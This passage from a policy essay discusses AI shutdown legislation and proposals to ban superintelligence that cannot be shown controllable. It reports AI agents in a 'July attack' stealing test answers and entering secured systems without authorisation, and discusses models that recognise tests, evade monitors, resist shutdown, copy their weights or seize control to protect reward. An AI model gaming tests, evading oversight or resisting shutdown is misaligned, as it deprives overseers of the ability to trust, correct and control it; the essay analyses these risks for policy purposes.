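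The bill addresses this by requiring officials to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Such options would also let officials act sooner. Suppose a complete shutdown costs customers $50 million and an uncontrolled system could do $10 billion of damage. The shutdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points. If switching to last year's version costs only $5 million and is just as safe as a shutdown, the threshold falls to 0.05 percentage points. Officials would rarely know these probabilities, but a cheaper response lets them act on weaker evidence.

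The power to shut down a company's main product could also be abused. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. A president could threaten a critic's company with an order or spare a friend's company from one. The bill offers some protection by requiring that an incident has occurred and that the response is proportionate. The secretary would also have to explain each order to Congress, and the company could ask the secretary to reconsider and take the case to a federal appeals court.

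These safeguards would be slow, though. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the secretary has five days to answer, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer, the request fails. The bill also sets no end date for an order. A company that eventually won in court could already have lost many of its customers, so Congress should at least give orders a short expiry date and require a judge to approve any extension.

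The July attack best supports the objection that detection may come too late. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. A shutdown order issued once OpenAI had made that connection could have prevented further attacks but not the first. H.R. 9917 does not expressly require companies to watch for incidents, and its 15-day reporting period starts only when they become aware of one. The EU's trading rules are better designed in this respect because they combine the power to stop with a duty to monitor. OpenAI's proposal for California would fill the same gap.

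A modest claim by the bill's supporters holds despite these objections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Knight's engineers had to work out how to stop their system while it was losing $10 million a minute. A company that has built and practised a shutdown procedure will lose less time, even if it notices the problem late.

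### California's second attempt

After the July attack, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. In September he issued an order asking experts to consider a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), and they published their recommendations in November. Under their proposals, developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them, which would relieve the pressure METR's employee described.

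Each developer would also need a shutdown plan that an independent evaluator had checked. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that companies would have to test how a shutdown could fail, for example because the model resists or has copied its weights elsewhere. He supports California's plan and thinks it is much stronger than anything he has seen another government propose.

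California could order a shutdown itself if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, whereas H.R. 9917 requires an incident to have occurred. California would also limit officials more tightly. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

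None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an order the following week so that state agencies could prepare for legislation, but his term ends on 4 January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority". All bills from the previous session expired on 30 November. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a special session in December is unlikely. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses.

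Companies may also challenge the law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it restricts free speech, regulates business outside California, or lets officials close a service without due process. The right to ask a judge to suspend an order should help the state answer the due process argument.

### A federal floor or a ceiling

Congress could override much of this work. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create federal oversight of the largest developers, including assessments by licensed independent organisations. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. That would probably block California's plans for 48-hour reports and compulsory audits. The state's shutdown power does not clearly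 fall into any of these categories, so companies and the state would probably fight over it in court.

Developers have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. A company that loses control of an agent should be containing it rather than working out which states need a report and when. Federal officials can also see threats that a state cannot. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

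But a federal ceiling would stop states from correcting a weak definition after an accident exposes it, as California is now trying to do. In November Trahan circulated a summary of a different version, which would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones "to create a federal floor". No bill text has followed. Lieu says he would reject a ceiling, and his opinion will carry more weight when he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. He wants Congress to pass his own bill, which is still in committee, before the session ends on 3 January.

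A federal minimum standard would not necessarily require companies to report twice, because SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress has not yet passed one.

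## Proposals to forbid AI that nobody can show to be controllable

Shutdown laws depend on people still being able to stop an AI system once it is running. Some researchers doubt that people could stop much more capable systems, and want governments to forbid building them until someone can show that people would stay in control. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Their case rests mostly on an argument about testing. Two mathematical proofs also seem to support it, though less than their titles suggest.

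### Agents that may pass every test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, sets out the argument about testing. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at Berkeley, wrote it with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns "long-term planning agents", which choose the plan they predict will best serve a goal over a long period.

1. A developer gives a capable agent of this type a long-term goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible. (Reward is the score that a system learning by trial and error tries to raise.)
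2. People might withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so the agent has an incentive to take control away from them.
3. A sufficiently capable agent could do this if it had the opportunity.
4. Offering a real opportunity as a test would be too dangerous. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well until its developer deploys it.
5. Passing tests therefore does not show that the agent is safe, and nobody has another reliable way to show it.
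6. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Whether an agent has the incentive in step 2 depends on how developers train it. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen argued that a very advanced agent will be good at maximising its reward, and that maximising that reward means eliminating anything that could interrupt it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do and treats tampering with the source of its reward as one possible way to get more. He thought the language models of 2024 did not fit this description well, because their ability came mostly from imitating human text.

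OpenAI's agents may have shown a mild form of this behaviour in the July attack, since stolen test answers would have raised their score without them doing the work. Seizing power to protect a reward would be far more extreme.

Cohen has also designed an agent that should lack the incentive. It works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it can collect before the door opens. Pressing the exit button ends the session, so the agent gains nothing from what the person does outside. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses. His proposed ban covers only agents that plan over long periods, and he would exempt systems that only imitate humans.

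A test is still useful when a model fails it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did before OpenAI shelved the model, but a pass is harder to interpret. Suppose one in ten agents of a new type would escape control if they could, and safe agents always pass. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous agents, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. But if four in five dangerous agents recognise the test and behave well, a pass lowers that chance only to about 8%, and the developer doesn't know which figure applies.

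There is now some evidence for this worry. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* describes early signs that models realise when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated test environments, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Developers can also read a model's written reasoning or study its internal workings. But the institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. So step 5 seems right for now, though Cohen would relax the ban if the science improved.

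METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out, well before the July attack, that testing before release does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or inside the company. This is a reason to forbid developers to build a system, and not merely to sell it, though such a ban may seem excessive. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens also have to take precautions long before anyone makes a product.

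"Sufficiently capable" is the hardest part to put into law. Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating how much computing power it takes to train an agent with them. He calls this crude and accepts that it would stop some harmless systems. It could also miss dangerous ones. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that limits on training are not enough because agents gain much of their ability from computation while they run, and proposes regulating them by how far they operate autonomously. A limit on training compute would apply equally to a model whether it answers single questions for one customer or runs a business unsupervised for another.

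Even if all five factual steps are right, step 6 requires a choice about who should bear an unknown risk. The ICRC makes the same choice when it proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and governments make it when they keep untested medicines off the market. A drug company can test its medicine in a trial, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, no existing trial could show whether a long-term planning agent is controllable, so the ban would last until researchers invented one.

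### Why no program can check every program

The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) seems to rule out such an invention. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong.

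Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose a harm checker always determines correctly whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and write a new program around it. The new program first runs T in isolation, where T cannot hurt anyone. If T finishes, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes.
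4. Applying the harm checker to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. To decide whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have discussed since 1742.

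To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody could guarantee its total containment.

The proof leaves open whether people can verify a particular system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers could also design an advanced AI system so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

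A checker could approve only programs that it can prove harmless and reject all others, including many that are harmless. Turing's result does not rule out such a checker, which would be enough for a law that allowed only AI shown to be controllable. The obstacle is practical. Alfonseca and colleagues note that mathematical verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as software for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would have to deal with epidemics and poverty. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

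The law has never required certainty about every possible program. In an earlier version of their article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) pointed out that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. If the lack of proof were a reason to ban superintelligence, it would also be a reason to ban phones. Hand's formula uses the probability of an accident, and in the 2021 article the researchers accept that approximate checks might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small number above zero. But people trust phone apps because of long experience with them, and nobody has experience with superintelligence.

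### The accountability horizon

The second proof, by Tibebu and Shemtaga, concerns how to divide responsibility for an outcome among people and AI agents that react to one another. Their theorem resembles Sparrow's argument about weapons. They set four conditions.

1. Only participants who helped to cause the outcome bear any responsibility.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
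3. At least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies where people and AI agents form a feedback loop, as when human traders and trading agents respond to each other. It assumes that each agent's behaviour mixes what a human would approve with choices of its own, and that the loop settles into a stable state. An agent's autonomy score is the fraction of its actions that fall outside human approval, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that its supervisor cannot infer.

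Let a be the lowest score among the agents in the loop and n the number of participants, human and artificial. Tibebu and Shemtaga proved that no participant can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − a. Together, the participants can therefore bear at most n(1 − a) of the responsibility. This is less than the whole when

a > 1 − 1/n

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three participants, it is about 0.67. Their example trading system scores 0.621, so the participants can bear up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is more than the required 1. If the score rises to 0.70, they can bear only 0.90, and nobody can take the remaining 10%. They checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which confirms the mathematics but does not test whether real trading firms fit the model.

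The second condition is much stricter than the law. In the earlier Hand example, the company had to pay for all $100 million of damage even though the accident had only a 5% probability. Under the second condition, it could bear no more than 5% of the responsibility. Most accidents are unlikely, so this condition would often leave a gap even when no AI was involved. To show that a fair division always exists below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga have to assume that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

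They also count AI agents among those who can bear responsibility. If the loop of three contains one trader and two agents, the trader can bear at most 38% of the responsibility in the first example, and the rest falls on the agents, which cannot pay damages. For a court that can hold only people and companies liable, the gap would appear well before the horizon.

One way to avoid the result is to remove the loop, for example by not letting agents adapt to their reviewers' responses while a decision is under way. Without a loop, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agents are. Another way is to make the agents less autonomous or easier to predict. Extra audits help only if they do this. Legislators can also drop the second condition, as they do whenever they impose strict liability, or hold a group jointly responsible, as the EU's product rules do. The theorem is therefore a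 good reason not to base liability on what each individual could foresee, but it gives little support to a ban.

### From an open statement to a criminal law

The best-known call for a ban is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. Its full text, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

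The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as Cohen and colleagues do, but does not require certainty. Scientists can reach a broad consensus about a particular design even though no procedure can check every program. The second condition would apply even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, since people might still object to its effects on their jobs or freedom. The statement does not specify who would decide when either condition has been met. This is normal for a petition, but a law would need to specify it.

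Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

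Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. The department would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

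With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters. The definition in the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can, or could easily be modified to, "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" sets a low threshold. Leading models already solve complex problems expertly and without help, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, so a prosecutor could argue that some products on sale today are superintelligent.

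Crowell & Moring list other criteria in the bill, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running despite attempts to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents entered secured systems without authorisation in July, so if meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover existing models. A narrower definition based on resisting control would fit the bill's purpose better, but a regulator would need a test for such resistance, and a capable model might detect the test.

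Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. His bill would prohibit models capable of this until federal safeguards were in place, and would punish employees who disabled those safeguards. Because the prohibition is conditional, the bill is closer to the Superintelligence Statement than to Sanders's permanent ban. Models already write much of their developers' code, so Khanna would have to define how much human direction is enough for such work not to count as recursive self-improvement.

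None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain, and Trump can veto a ban.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

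As described so far, the compact would not forbid anything. Governments would promise to keep humans in control without saying what they would do if a company could not show that its next model is controllable. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could cover the countries where the leading developers work, but G20 declarations are not normally legally binding.

Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare British companies rules that their rivals don't face. It also means Britain will have no law of its own to offer as a model, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September.

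### Capability limits and perplexity

On the day of Burnham's speech, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

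OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

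A company can easily measure perplexity during training, before it turns the model into an agent. Perplexity may also indicate hidden ability. Cohen said in his 2024 interview that predicting what a person will write can require more intelligence than the person used to write it, and that further training might make this intelligence usable for other purposes.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. A company could double that to 4 by halving the probability of every sensible word and spreading the rest over nonsense. The model would look much weaker but would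 still rank the sensible words in the same order.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since that could make models more capable without improving their perplexity. Cohen considers agents trained by reinforcement learning the main danger and systems that imitate text relatively safe. If he is right, Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit on perplexity alone could encourage companies to build the agents that Cohen wants to ban. A limit based on several measures, including how long an agent can work unsupervised, would be harder to game, but it would also be more difficult to agree on.

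| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift the restriction | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | A reliable way to show that they are safe | Needs legislation |
| Superintelligence Statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | None |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced development | Repeal of the ban; new federal rules for the pause | Criminal law, if passed |
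| Manchester Compact | Nothing specific so far | Not applicable | Probably political only |
| Altman and Brockman | Models above an agreed level | Adequate safeguards at each level | Voluntary agreement |

Capability limits have an advantage over a ban because companies could keep selling useful models and learn from each level before moving to the next. Cohen would reply that lessons from agents that cannot recognise a test may be worthless for the first agent that can. Someone would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and a company that had spent billions on a model should not make that decision alone. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless a government approved it.

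### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres and specialised chips from a few suppliers, and inspectors could monitor both. Monitoring will probably become harder. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today will take about a thousandth of that in ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more computers, many of them doing ordinary work. Inspections could also expose trade and military secrets, so governments would be reluctant to allow them.

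Opponents of a ban also share Trump's worry that slowing down would only give a rival the lead. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would still face the danger and have less influence over how China handled it. Sanders and Casar's bill tries to address this objection by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

Whether rival governments would agree to a treaty depends on whether they think superintelligence would be controllable. If each thinks that the first country to build it will control it, each has a reason to cheat. If both think that nobody would control it, neither sees a benefit in building it first, and each prefers to stop as long as it can verify that the other has stopped too. Better evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable would therefore make a treaty easier to reach as well as more necessary. Governments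 that disagree about this evidence will find it hard to trust each other, even with good inspections.

### What a ban would cost

A ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical and scientific progress. If superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, a ten-year ban would cause 100 million deaths. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. A 50-year ban would have to lower it by more than 6.25 points, which is a reason to prefer a ban with conditions for ending it over a permanent one.

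Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A ten-year ban that removed even a quarter of that risk would pass the test, and a 50-year ban would nearly pass. But his figure is a judgment that nobody can check against past cases, and it also includes outcomes less severe than human extinction.

Less dangerous systems might also provide some of the benefits. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI tools can help solve pressing problems without superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. If such tools could save half of the 10 million lives, the threshold for a ten-year ban would fall to about 0.6 points. Companies would still be tempted to turn a capable Scientist AI into an agent,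 because customers pay for completed tasks as well as explanations.

Finally, a ban would give governments a great deal of power. An agency that can inspect data centres, approve models and dissolve companies could be abused for political ends, just as a power to order shutdowns could, and an international inspectorate would be harder for voters to remove. Supporters can answer that a company or government in control of a superintelligence would have far more power than any regulator. This answer applies only if a superintelligence can be controlled. Many supporters doubt that it can, but a ban has to allow for both possibilities. Exempting military research would make matters worse, because an army could then secretly build the system that everyone else was forbidden to build.
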